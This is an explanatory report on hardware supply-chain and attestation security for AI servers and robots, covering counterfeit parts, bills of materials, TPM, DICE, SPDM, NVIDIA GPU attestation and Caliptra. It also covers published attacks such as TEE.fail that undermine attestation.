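ERAI, a company that collects reports of faulty and fake electronic parts, recorded 748 parts in 2025 (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*). About 69% were suspected counterfeits. Of these, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two-thirds of those with a known result had passed. The true share may be higher, because people who report a bad part often leave out the tests it passed.

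Programmable logic chips, which servers such as the B300 contain, were the most commonly reported type, at more than 15%. Over a third of the reported parts were still in production, so buying only current parts is not a reliable defence.

Reports to ERAI fell by 29% in 2025 while chip sales rose by about 26%, so they do not show the growing danger from counterfeits that Osborne describes for AI hardware. One unusually large US government report from 2024 accounts for most of the fall. The reports are also voluntary, and only 4% came from the companies that make the components, so they are weak evidence of how many counterfeits go unnoticed. Akhoundov suggests that advanced AI chips are harder to fake, so the cheaper chips around a GPU may be a bigger worry than the GPU itself.

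### Cloud services

A robot's firmware list does not cover the software on its maker's servers. CISA says that cloud software should have SBOMs too, but acknowledges that the software may change so often that a new SBOM for every change would overwhelm suppliers and customers. It suggests that customers could request a snapshot automatically. The G7's field for data flows would at least record which outside services an AI system contacts.

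A bill of materials might have alerted owners of Unitree's Go1 to the robot's hidden tunnel service. It would not have revealed the missing ownership check on Unitree's server, because a list of components does not show which checks the software makes.

### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers worry that these lists give away trade secrets. An SBOM contains names and versions rather than source code, but it can still tell competitors which companies a supplier buys from. CISA says suppliers may restrict a list to authorised customers and withhold some details. They should distinguish details they are withholding from details they don't know, and buyers may treat a list without essential information as incomplete. Under CISA's framework, the most sensitive commercial fields in an HBOM, such as delivery times and the share bought from each supplier, are not needed for security, so a supplier can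 omit them when a buyer requests the list for that purpose.

The other objection is that a list tells attackers which products contain old, vulnerable code. A common reply is that attackers can find this out from the firmware anyway, and Yu and colleagues' RelicBOM does this kind of analysis for less than half a US cent per file. But their results also show how much such an analysis misses, so a complete list would save an attacker some work. Restricting access to the list helps only a little, because an attacker can be a customer or steal the list from one.

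Even so, operators probably gain more from the lists than attackers do. An operator has to check every machine, while an attacker needs only one flaw in one product and can try an exploit to see whether it works. Binarly found the old lighttpd code without a list from AMI, Intel or Lenovo, but most people running those servers would not have known how to find it.

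## How a device attests to its firmware

An operator who wants to confirm that a patch took effect needs better evidence than the firmware's self-reported version number. In attestation, tamper-resistant code measures each piece of firmware before it runs, and the device signs the measurements with a key that the measured firmware can't misuse.

### From power-on to verdict

The vocabulary of attestation comes largely from RFC 9334, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. RFC 9334 itself is informational and not a formal standard. Its authors, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, use the example of a device with three layers of start-up code: a program in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader and an operating system kernel. Attestation of such a device could go as follows:

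1. At power-on the processor runs the program in ROM, which nobody can rewrite. This program hashes the bootloader, records the hash and then starts the bootloader.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, records that hash too and starts the kernel.
3. Some time later, the verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the result.
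5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and follows the certificates from the signing key up to a manufacturer it trusts.
6. It compares the measurements with reference values and applies a policy. The policy might accept two recent firmware versions, for example, but refuse any device with its debugging port open.

Each layer has to measure the next one before starting it, because a malicious bootloader that measured itself could record the hash of the genuine one. If the ROM has already recorded the malicious bootloader's hash, the bootloader runs too late to prevent it. Nothing measures the ROM, which is the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claim that it works correctly.

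The verifier chooses a new number, called a nonce, for each request, and the device's signature must cover it. This prevents an attacker from saving a report made while the device ran approved firmware and sending it again after installing something else, because the old signature wouldn't cover the new nonce.

The table lists the roles in RFC 9334, using the example of an AI company that runs its model on a rented NVIDIA GPU.

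| Role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed claims about itself, called evidence | The GPU |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence and issues a result | A checking program in the company's virtual machine |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The company's server that holds the key to the model |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign properly | NVIDIA, through the GPU's certificates |
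| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | NVIDIA, through an online service |
| Verifier owner | Sets the policy for judging evidence | The company's security staff |
| Relying party owner | Sets the policy for acting on results | The company's security staff |

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device gets a result from the verifier and shows it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A device can use one passport with several relying parties, but its firmware may have changed since the verifier issued the passport.

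In one of the RFC's examples, a manufacturer releases a machine learning model, or the key to decrypt one, only to a device that passes attestation. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating such a release as a lease that the device must renew with fresh evidence, since the device's state can change after the first check. It also recommends that the verifier separately check where the model came from, because an approved device can load a poisoned model.

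### Many measurements in one register

A server may run dozens of pieces of code while it starts, and a security chip has room for only a few measurements. The most common such chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), therefore combines them. It has a small set of registers that hold hashes, and the start-up code cannot write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend a register with a new measurement *m*:

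R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-384, and ‖ again means concatenation. The register begins at a fixed value when the machine starts, and its final value depends on every measurement and on their order.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works:

R<sub>new</sub> = (31 × R<sub>old</sub> + m) mod 97

"Mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the approved bootloader, kernel and drivers have measurements 12, 45 and 7, and an attacker alters the kernel so that its measurement becomes 46.

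| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| Bootloader | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Drivers | 7 | 33 | 7 | 64 |

For the approved kernel, 31 × 12 + 45 = 417, which leaves a remainder of 29. The altered kernel leaves 30, and this difference changes the final value, so the device reports 64 where the verifier expected 33. The final value also depends on the order of measurement, and would be 71 if the approved kernel were measured before the bootloader.

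The verifier can tell from the 64 that something changed, but not what. To help identify the change, the device keeps an event log, an ordinary file that lists each measurement and what it belongs to. Here the log reads 12, 46, 7. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and gets 64, which matches the signed register, so the log is consistent with what the device recorded. It then compares the entries with the reference values and finds that the kernel is the first to differ.

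The log needs no protection of its own. If the attacker changes the 46 in it back to 45, the calculation gives 33, which does not match the signed 64. The verifier then can't tell which stage was altered, but it should reject the machine. Even if the log is unaltered, the verifier should be wary of entries after the first unexpected value. The genuine bootloader recorded the 46, but the altered kernel recorded the 7 and could have measured one set of drivers and loaded another.

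The toy function is not secure. An altered kernel could record 73 for the drivers instead of 7. The register would then hold the approved value, because 31 × 30 + 73 = 1,003, which leaves 33, and a forged log reading 12, 45, 7 would pass. With a real hash function, finding a measurement that returns the register to an approved value would take an infeasible number of attempts.

The TPM signs its registers and the nonce in a report called a quote, using a key that can sign only such reports. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) describes how a verifier establishes that this key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM leaves the factory with another key, which the manufacturer has certified but can only decrypt. The verifier encrypts a secret so that only this TPM can recover it, and the TPM returns the secret to show that it holds the factory key.

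However, a TPM relies on the start-up code for measurements and accepts whatever hashes that code supplies. Its quote can therefore be trusted only if the first code that ran was trustworthy.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Before code runs, secure boot checks its signature and blocks it unless the signature is approved, while measured boot records its hash and lets it run either way.

Measured boot can catch code that secure boot allows. Without rollback protection, secure boot accepts old firmware with known flaws because its signature is still valid. Measured boot records the firmware's hash, which differs from the fixed version's, so a verifier can reject it. Wisehart makes the same point about malicious drivers with valid signatures.

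Each computer stores its own copy of Secure Boot's list of unwanted code, so a new entry has no effect on a computer until it receives the update. An operator who uses measured boot can instead change the policy on the verifier, and the change applies to every machine at its next check.

By the time a verifier sees a bad measurement, the malicious code is already running. Operators therefore withhold things the machine needs unless its measurements are good. A company's certificate authority can deny a certificate to a machine that fails, so that other machines won't connect to it. A TPM can also seal a secret, such as the key to the server's drives, and release it only if chosen registers hold the right values. An altered bootloader would then start, but the data would stay encrypted.

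An official firmware update also produces new hashes, so the TPM would refuse to release a key sealed to the old ones. Wisehart's solution is to seal the key to a policy instead of fixed values, so that whoever holds a certain signing key can approve new measurements, though this gives attackers a reason to steal the signing key.

Reference values also need updating after each new firmware release, or the operator will reject correctly patched servers. Wisehart, an enthusiast for the method, calls measuring every step on every machine "a tremendous undertaking".

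Many devices use both methods, but neither examines code that its designers left out of the checks. Supermicro's X13SEM-F verified only the bootloader at start-up, so it did not check the altered kernel. If it had also measured only the bootloader, the altered kernel would have been missing from the record too.

### DICE: keys made from firmware

A power supply or network card may be too small or cheap to have its own TPM. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies the TPM, also specifies a lighter method called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE). Under DICE, the signing key depends on the firmware measurements, so different firmware gets a different key, whereas a TPM uses a fixed key to sign measurements that change.

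The manufacturer puts a random secret into each chip. When the chip starts, each layer of code combines its own secret with the hash of the next layer to make a secret for that layer:

S<sub>next</sub> = HMAC(S<sub>current</sub>, H(next layer's code))

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input, so nobody who lacks S<sub>current</sub> can work out S<sub>next</sub>. The current layer uses S<sub>next</sub> to generate a pair of signing keys for the next layer, then signs a certificate containing the public key and the hash of the next layer's code. It then passes S<sub>next</sub> to the next layer but withholds S<sub>current</sub>.

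Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip companies can build into their products. According to its specification, maintained by the industry group CHIPS Alliance (2025), the hardware briefly uses the factory secret at each cold start to derive the chip's long-term identity, then erases its working copy. The first firmware layer's secret depends on that layer's hash and on whether the chip's debugging functions are unlocked. Unlocking them to read the chip's memory therefore changes the chip's keys, and the certificate records the change.

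If an attacker replaces the last layer of firmware, the layer before it computes a different hash, and the replacement gets a new key and a certificate containing that hash. A verifier will find that the hash is not on its list of accepted hashes. To pass as the genuine firmware, the attacker would need the genuine firmware's key, which depends on a secret that the earlier layer has not passed on.

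This also helps after a key is stolen. If a flaw in version 1 of the last layer lets an attacker copy that layer's key, the manufacturer can release version 2, which has a different hash and so a different key. The stolen key still works, but only with a certificate for version 1, which the verifier can stop accepting. No update helps if the attacker has the factory secret, because the attacker can derive every later secret from it and from hashes that anyone can compute.

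Caliptra partly protects against an attacker who copied a chip's factory secret before delivery. The buyer of a new chip can permanently add 32 bytes of their own randomness, from which the chip derives a second identity that the attacker can't derive. The buyer has to register this identity over a connection that the attacker cannot intercept, because at that moment the attacker can still imitate the chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges this limit and also that the method does not protect chips whose secrets leak after the buyer has added the randomness, for example during a repair.

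### SPDM: how components report to a host

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards group DMTF, provides a common way to query the dozen kinds of component a server may contain. The requester, often the BMC or a driver on the main processor, fetches a component's certificates, sends a nonce and requests measurements. The component, called the responder, returns the measurements with a signature. The two can also agree on encryption keys for later traffic.

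SPDM works for very different kinds of components. NVIDIA's H100 GPUs use it, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* reports that the company's newest network processor does too. Operators have particular reason to want attestation reports from network processors, because a compromised one may be able to alter a model in the server's memory.

NVIDIA describes this process for the switch trays in its GB200 racks. Each tray has five ERoT chips: one for the BMC, one for an FPGA, one for the main processor's start-up firmware and one for each of two NVSwitch chips. Each ERoT measures its own firmware and the two memory chips that hold the firmware of the component it protects. The BMC collects the signed measurements.

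An outside verifier logs in to the BMC through Redfish, the management interface in which AMI's 2025 flaw occurred, and gets a list of the five. It downloads each one's certificates, sends a nonce and collects the signed results when they are ready. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, so the verifier should know how many to expect. The BMC could not change a report, even the one on its own firmware, without breaking the signature, because the signing keys are in the ERoT chips.

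An administrator can also request the reports from the tray's operating system. The nonce is optional there, and if the administrator omits it, the BMC generates one. Omitting it is a poor choice for anyone who suspects the BMC, which could then return an old report with its old nonce. The administrator couldn't detect this without a chosen nonce to compare against the one in the report.

The ERoT chips do not measure everything on the tray. A TPM measures the operating system's bootloaders and some of the start-up settings, but a verifier cannot get its quotes through the BMC. A full check therefore requires two kinds of report, and a remote verifier needs two network connections to get them. The check does not cover firmware that neither the ERoTs nor the TPM measures.

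Attestation is also limited in detail. BMC firmware is normally one large signed image with one measurement, according to a talk by engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense that CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed for an October conference. If the hash is wrong, the verifier can't tell whether someone changed the web server or the kernel. The speakers proposed hashing each software package separately and combining the hashes into one value that the boot signature also covers. An operator could then link each entry in a bill of materials to code that the machine measured at start-up. With a single hash for the image, the operator can link only the list as a whole.

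SPDM has also lacked a standard way for operators to add their own certificate to a device alongside the manufacturer's, so they have had to work with each supplier's proprietary method. Engineers from Google and AMD presented a specification for this at the same conference and expect SPDM 1.5 to include it.

### NVIDIA's GPU attestation in full

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, one generation before the B300. It publishes only an outline of how the system works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting messages and reading its patents. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, one of which they assigned to a single virtual machine.

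NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, built on either AMD's or Intel's version of the technology. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key specific to that machine, so the cloud provider's software and staff can't read it. The customer's data starts out in the virtual machine, and attestation is meant to establish that the GPU is a safe place to send it.

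#### Starting the GPU

The H100 contains several small processors that manage and protect it. According to an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's forum, an external security chip from Microchip starts first (on boards that have one), followed in order by the Foundation Security Processor, the GPU System Processor and the Secure Processor. The external chip and a ROM inside the GPU both check the Foundation Security Processor's firmware. That processor then checks the signature on the first firmware for the GPU System Processor. This firmware arrives with the driver each time and is not stored on the card.

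The H100 uses secure boot for these processors and also measures their firmware. Outsiders can't tell for certain which processor signs the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names the Foundation Security Processor but the patents name the Secure Processor. Gu and colleagues think which one signs makes no difference to security, since both are inside the protected part of the chip.

#### Certificates and revocation

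NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

The verifier, a program inside the virtual machine, assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching chain, so the verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy.

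It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This lets NVIDIA withdraw trust from a GPU whose key has leaked, even though the key still produces valid signatures. The check needs a connection to NVIDIA, which a factory or ship running AI offline may not have. Microsoft notes that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation checks and have to check locally instead.

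#### The report and the reference values

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier checks the report's signature with the attestation certificate.

The verifier then looks up the two versions in NVIDIA's reference-value service and downloads a file for each. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root certificate itself. It compiles a list of allowed values from the two files and compares each record with that list. If any record differs, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and start work.

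The verifier fetches the reference file for whichever firmware version the GPU reports. A match therefore shows that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, but not that it is the latest. An operator can exclude a version with a known flaw by setting a minimum version in the policy.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its key, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. This arrangement is convenient for customers who worry about the cloud provider, but it doesn't help them check NVIDIA itself.

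#### The link to the virtual machine

Before the GPU's main control firmware starts, the driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU and agrees on a master secret. The two sides use this secret to derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The design treats the cable and circuits between the processor and the GPU as untrusted, so data passes through a shared area of ordinary memory. The sender encrypts or signs the data before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it or checks the signature.

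When protection is on, the GPU also blocks the host from reading most of the values it could otherwise read. Gu and colleagues read every address in the range through which a host normally controls an H100, more than four million in all. The share that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with protection off to about 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses, with it on. NVIDIA has not published what most of those 1,042 addresses are for.

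The encrypted link has small gaps. Commands to the GPU's control processor are encrypted, but the pointers that track the command queue are not, so an attacker on the host could watch the activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands. Gu and colleagues reported this and other findings to NVIDIA. They also saw the software that transfers a customer's data, including model weights, obtain encryption keys, but because that software is closed-source, they could not confirm how it protects each kind of data.

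An outsider who relies on the verdict on the GPU must also trust the virtual machine in which the verifier ran, because a compromised machine could report any verdict. The company in the earlier example would therefore want a report on the virtual machine from the AMD or Intel processor, as well as the GPU's own report, before releasing the key to its model. Researchers have found several flaws in both AMD's and Intel's systems for this, and Gu and colleagues warn that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

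A large model needs several GPUs, and each has to pass attestation. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor but leaves the much faster traffic between GPUs unencrypted to preserve speed. Gu and colleagues expected the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt those links too.

### Caliptra

Much of the H100's root of trust is secret, and other chip makers have their own secret designs. A buyer of a server with parts from ten suppliers may depend on ten secret designs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 to replace them with a single design that anyone can read. At the launch, Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said that low-level hardware security needed "greater transparency and consistency", according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust into Every Chip*.

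Caliptra is a design for a small block inside a larger chip, such as a processor, GPU, network card or drive controller. It has its own processor core, isolated from the rest of the chip, and is among the first parts to start. In its simpler mode, Caliptra leaves booting the rest of the chip to other start-up code, which hashes each piece of firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running the firmware. Caliptra stores the hashes and signs reports about them with DICE keys. It can also sign on behalf of an SPDM responder elsewhere in the chip.

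Until its main firmware is running, Caliptra can store only eight of these measurements. If the chip submits more, Caliptra must disable attestation until the next cold start, which is better than signing an incomplete record. But Caliptra can't detect when the rest of the chip fails to submit a measurement, so the first start-up code outside Caliptra must be trustworthy too.

Version 2.0 added a second mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip. In this mode, Caliptra receives the chip's firmware over a direct connection, typically from a BMC, and checks and measures it before the chip can run it. In either mode, the manufacturer must sign Caliptra's own firmware, and Caliptra can also require the chip owner's signature. A cloud company could therefore block a genuine release that it had not yet tested.

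Caliptra needs little chip area and starts quickly. The specification gives an area of about a quarter of a square millimetre, and less than 200 milliseconds to start and generate the DICE certificates. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, gives the size of the later, larger version as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key handling. That version can also manage storage drives' encryption keys.

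Outside firms check the design with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to test whether a circuit has certain properties. The project publishes its tests and their results. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) adds that independent auditors have reviewed the circuit design, ROM and firmware under an Open Compute Project scheme. Outsiders can see far more of this design than of the H100's security processors, but these checks don't show whether a factory built a particular chip to that design. The specification leaves that to the manufacturer.

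It is hard to find out which chips on sale contain Caliptra. The specification calls it a "committed intercept" (industry language for a firm plan to include it) for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips. Microsoft claimed "broad adoption" in October 2025 without naming a product.

ASPEED's *Server Management* says that the AST2700 series, the successor to the BMC chips in many of today's servers, uses Caliptra. Axiado, which also makes server management chips, has built Caliptra into its control chip and demonstrated it with two generations of AMD's EPYC server processors. Neither company's statement shows how many of these chips data centres use. A Caliptra block in the BMC chip also does not make the processor or GPU beside it attest in the same way, and the AMD processors in Axiado's demonstration did not need to contain Caliptra.

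There is even less public evidence for AI accelerators. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but the security processors that Gu and colleagues describe in the H100 are NVIDIA's own. Buyers who want Caliptra should ask exactly which chip and version they are getting, and whether Caliptra's attestation is switched on in the finished server.

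## What a valid attestation report leaves unproved

Suppose an operator asks a rented AI server for an attestation report, and the signature, the nonce and every hash check out. The operator then knows that someone with a manufacturer-certified key signed a set of approved measurements after the nonce arrived. The report does not prove four other things most buyers want to know: that the firmware is safe, that the check covered the whole machine, that the machine is still in the same state, and that the report came from the machine they are paying for.

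### Approved firmware with unknown flaws

A matching hash shows that the firmware is an approved release, but manufacturers regularly approve releases with flaws they have not found yet. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system for confidential virtual machines, likewise explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, and that this code can still be wrong.

The firmware that produces the reports has flaws too. On AMD's EPYC server processors, a small security processor runs the SEV firmware and signs the reports. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let an attacker run their own code in that firmware. It lists fixes released between 10 November and 15 December 2025 for several generations of server processor, and on 30 January 2026 for some embedded models. Before those dates, a server with AMD's newest firmware could have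 passed attestation and still had the flaw. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed more EPYC flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found, including one that could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface inside the chip.

Some reference values also belong to code that the customer cannot examine. Google publishes the compiled start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs its measurements, but does not publish the source code. Microsoft has published the source of the layer that runs beneath a customer's operating system in Azure, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy matches it. Both examples come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. In either cloud, a match shows that the provider's chosen code is running, but the customer must trust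 the provider about what that code does.

### Parts of the machine that nobody measures

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, contain a microcontroller that schedules work and can access the GPU's protected memory. Hasan (2025) explains in *FAARM* that the operating system's driver loads this microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary folder and that nothing checks a signature on it. Anyone who controls the operating system can therefore replace the firmware.

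The MOLE attack used the firmware on a GPU's microcontroller to reach data that a trusted execution environment (TEE) was supposed to protect from the operating system. It copied that data at more than 40 megabytes a second and could change an AI model's results while the GPU appeared to work normally. An attestation report could describe the protected software accurately and still miss the attack, because nobody had measured the microcontroller's firmware.

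Hasan proposes that code at the processor's highest privilege level, out of the operating system's reach, should check the firmware's signature and version and then lock the memory that holds it. Without the lock, an attacker could swap the firmware after the check and before the microcontroller runs it. His prototype rejected altered firmware and took 1.34 milliseconds per check, but he tested it only in emulation, on an online programming service. The test shows that the sequence of checks makes sense, but it is poor evidence about speed or security on a real chip. He suggests trying the design on boards with a processor from Rockchip, which also supplies the main processor in Unitree's G1 robot.

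Servers have similar gaps. A cloud host gives each virtual machine a set of ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware and can contain small programs for its kernel to run. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which a malicious host used these tables to put its own code into the kernel, because the start-up measurements did not cover them. Intel's start-up firmware can measure the tables, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so its customers have nothing to compare the measurements with.

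Some GPUs can't produce an attestation report. NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation needs a data-centre GPU (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026), so it doesn't help a customer who rents time on a consumer card.

### What happens after start-up

Most measurements in a report date from when the machine started. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in a running program, the program's start-up hash stays the same. A new report usually contains the same start-up hashes with a new nonce.

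Repeated attestation requests still have some value, because a machine that has restarted with different firmware will fail the next one. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that repeatedly checks its members this way for as long as they take part.

To learn what a program does after it starts, a verifier needs a record of its behaviour. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from NVIDIA, presents a system that keeps such a record for programs that use both a CPU and a GPU. A program consists of short blocks of instructions, and each block can lead only to certain others. WarpGuard maps these permitted jumps in advance. While the program runs, added code records which blocks it passes through, and a verifier compares this record with the map.

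Control-flow attestation checks the jumps a program makes while running against a map of the jumps it is allowed to make. This can catch attacks that leave every file intact. For example, an attacker can feed a program oversized input that overwrites a return address, so that the program jumps to a different part of its own code. The code's hash still matches, but the check can detect the jump because it is not on the map.

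A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to keep separate notes on. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose active members all carry out the same instruction, so WarpGuard makes one note per warp. It also records which GPU program the processor started, from where and with what settings. Lindenmeier and colleagues give an example in which an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another of the robot's own models, which reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. Both models are genuine, so a check of their hashes alone would accept either.

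WarpGuard was tested on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. An overflow on the GPU made a program run a function that added 10 to a value instead of one that added 1, and the verifier detected the illegal jump. The paper explains how WarpGuard should detect the swapped-model attack but does not test it. The prototype relies on a person to inspect the records of which GPU program started where, and it collects the processor's records without checking them.

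WarpGuard made eight AI models between 15.5 and 120 times slower when it recorded every block of code. Recording only the start of each function reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, but could miss an attack that stays within one function. An image classifier still ran 82 times a second in this faster mode, which is plenty for many robots. One object detector took four and a half seconds per run in the detailed mode, so a robot walking at a metre per second would cover four and a half metres between runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overheads moderate, which is fair only for the faster mode. Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools they used to insert the recording code. Some processors have tracing circuits that do the same job with less than 5% overhead, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

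WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system and GPU drivers have not been compromised. It defends against flaws in applications, and an attacker who controls the firmware underneath could falsify its records. It would not have detected the altered weights in Eclypsium's demonstration either, because the GPU runs the same instructions whatever the weights are. Even an attacker confined to the GPU might erase the records before the processor collects them, because they are stored in memory that the attacked program can write to.

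### Signing keys stolen from memory

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, with which they could forge attestation reports from fully updated servers. It exploits the way server processors encrypt the memory of a TEE. In simplified form, the processor computes the ciphertext *C* as

C = E<sub>K</sub>(address, data)

where K is a key that stays inside the processor. Nothing in the formula changes over time. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values without being able to decrypt them. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, compares the result to a codebook. An attacker who gets the processor to write known data can record the matching ciphertext and look it up later.

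The eavesdropper needs physical access to the server to fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

They aimed it at the Intel program that vouches for a machine's attestation keys. When this program signs something, it picks a secret number *k* for that one signature and looks up values in a table according to the digits of *k*. By recognising the ciphertext of the values it looked up, the team could work out *k*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

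s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + r·d) mod n

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = r<sup>−1</sup>(s·k − h) mod n

One signature is therefore enough. The team extracted keys from machines that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest status, and could then sign reports containing any measurements on any computer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged report verified as "UpToDate" even though its measurements were nonsensical.

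A month before TEE.fail, researchers from the same two universities disclosed WireTap, which recovered a signing key from older Intel servers in under 45 minutes with similarly cheap equipment. TEE.fail extended that attack to current servers with DDR5 memory. It affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, according to Intel (2025). On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. Another team's attack, Battering RAM, used an interposer to make two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Keysight reports that it allowed falsified attestation on AMD machines.

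An attacker can forge a report without entering the data centre the customer has in mind. The forged report carries the identity of the machine whose key the attacker extracted, but many verifiers accept any genuine Intel machine, so the attacker can use the key from a server they bought.

### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking it, by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The software they tested accepted the report as if it came from their own machine. This let them run a chatbot interface that passed NVIDIA's check with no TEE protection.

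The nonce does not prevent this, because an attacker can pass it to a genuine GPU somewhere else and return that GPU's signed response. The verifier has to confirm that the GPU that signed the response is the one connected to the customer's virtual machine. The virtual machine can confirm that connection, but only if its own report is genuine, and TEE.fail had already made it possible to forge that report.

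A chatbot's website may have a valid certificate and show a valid attestation report even though the two belong to different computers. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how an attacker between the user and the genuine service could read each request and pass it on. The user would get the expected answer and have no reason to suspect that anyone else had read the question.

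### The microcode and version number beneath the report

A processor carries out many of its instructions using microcode, which the manufacturer can update. AMD's processors are supposed to load only microcode that AMD has signed. But the loader in the processor's read-only memory used an insecure hash to check the signature, so an attacker with administrator rights on the server could load their own microcode. The personal blog Unmitigated Risk credits Google with finding the flaw, CVE-2024-56161, in February 2025. It affected four generations of EPYC processor, from Naples to Genoa, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*.

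AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker must already be an administrator. That requirement offers little protection in confidential computing, which is meant to keep out the cloud provider's administrators, among others. Malicious microcode can change what a virtual machine's instructions do without changing its code, so the hash still matches the code the customer approved.

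AMD released new microcode, and on some servers new SEV firmware, so that a customer can see in the attestation report whether the fix is active. The customer then depends on the report being truthful about versions. AMD designed its signing keys to guarantee this. Each firmware version gets its own secret, and the secret for an older version is the hash of the next newer one:

S<sub>v−1</sub> = H(S<sub>v</sub>)

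Nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone who breaks into version 5 cannot work out the secret for version 6. But anyone who has the root secret at the top of the chain can compute the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker who does this can run old, vulnerable firmware and sign reports as if it were the latest version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first step of their attack a legacy problem that the company dealt with in 2021, and says it is impossible on newer firmware. AMD told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depended on the first. But an attacker who controls a server can reinstall firmware from before the 2021 fix and use the stolen secret to hide the downgrade, which the version-specific keys were meant to expose.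 Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on later generations.

### Why physical attacks matter more in some places

Intel says that physical attacks like TEE.fail remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no plans for a fix. Both companies had already excluded such attacks in earlier technical papers. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm the decision to leave physical security to whoever hosts the machine. But many people pay for confidential computing because they do not trust the host, and they cannot learn from a product name or a green "UpToDate" result that they still have to trust it.

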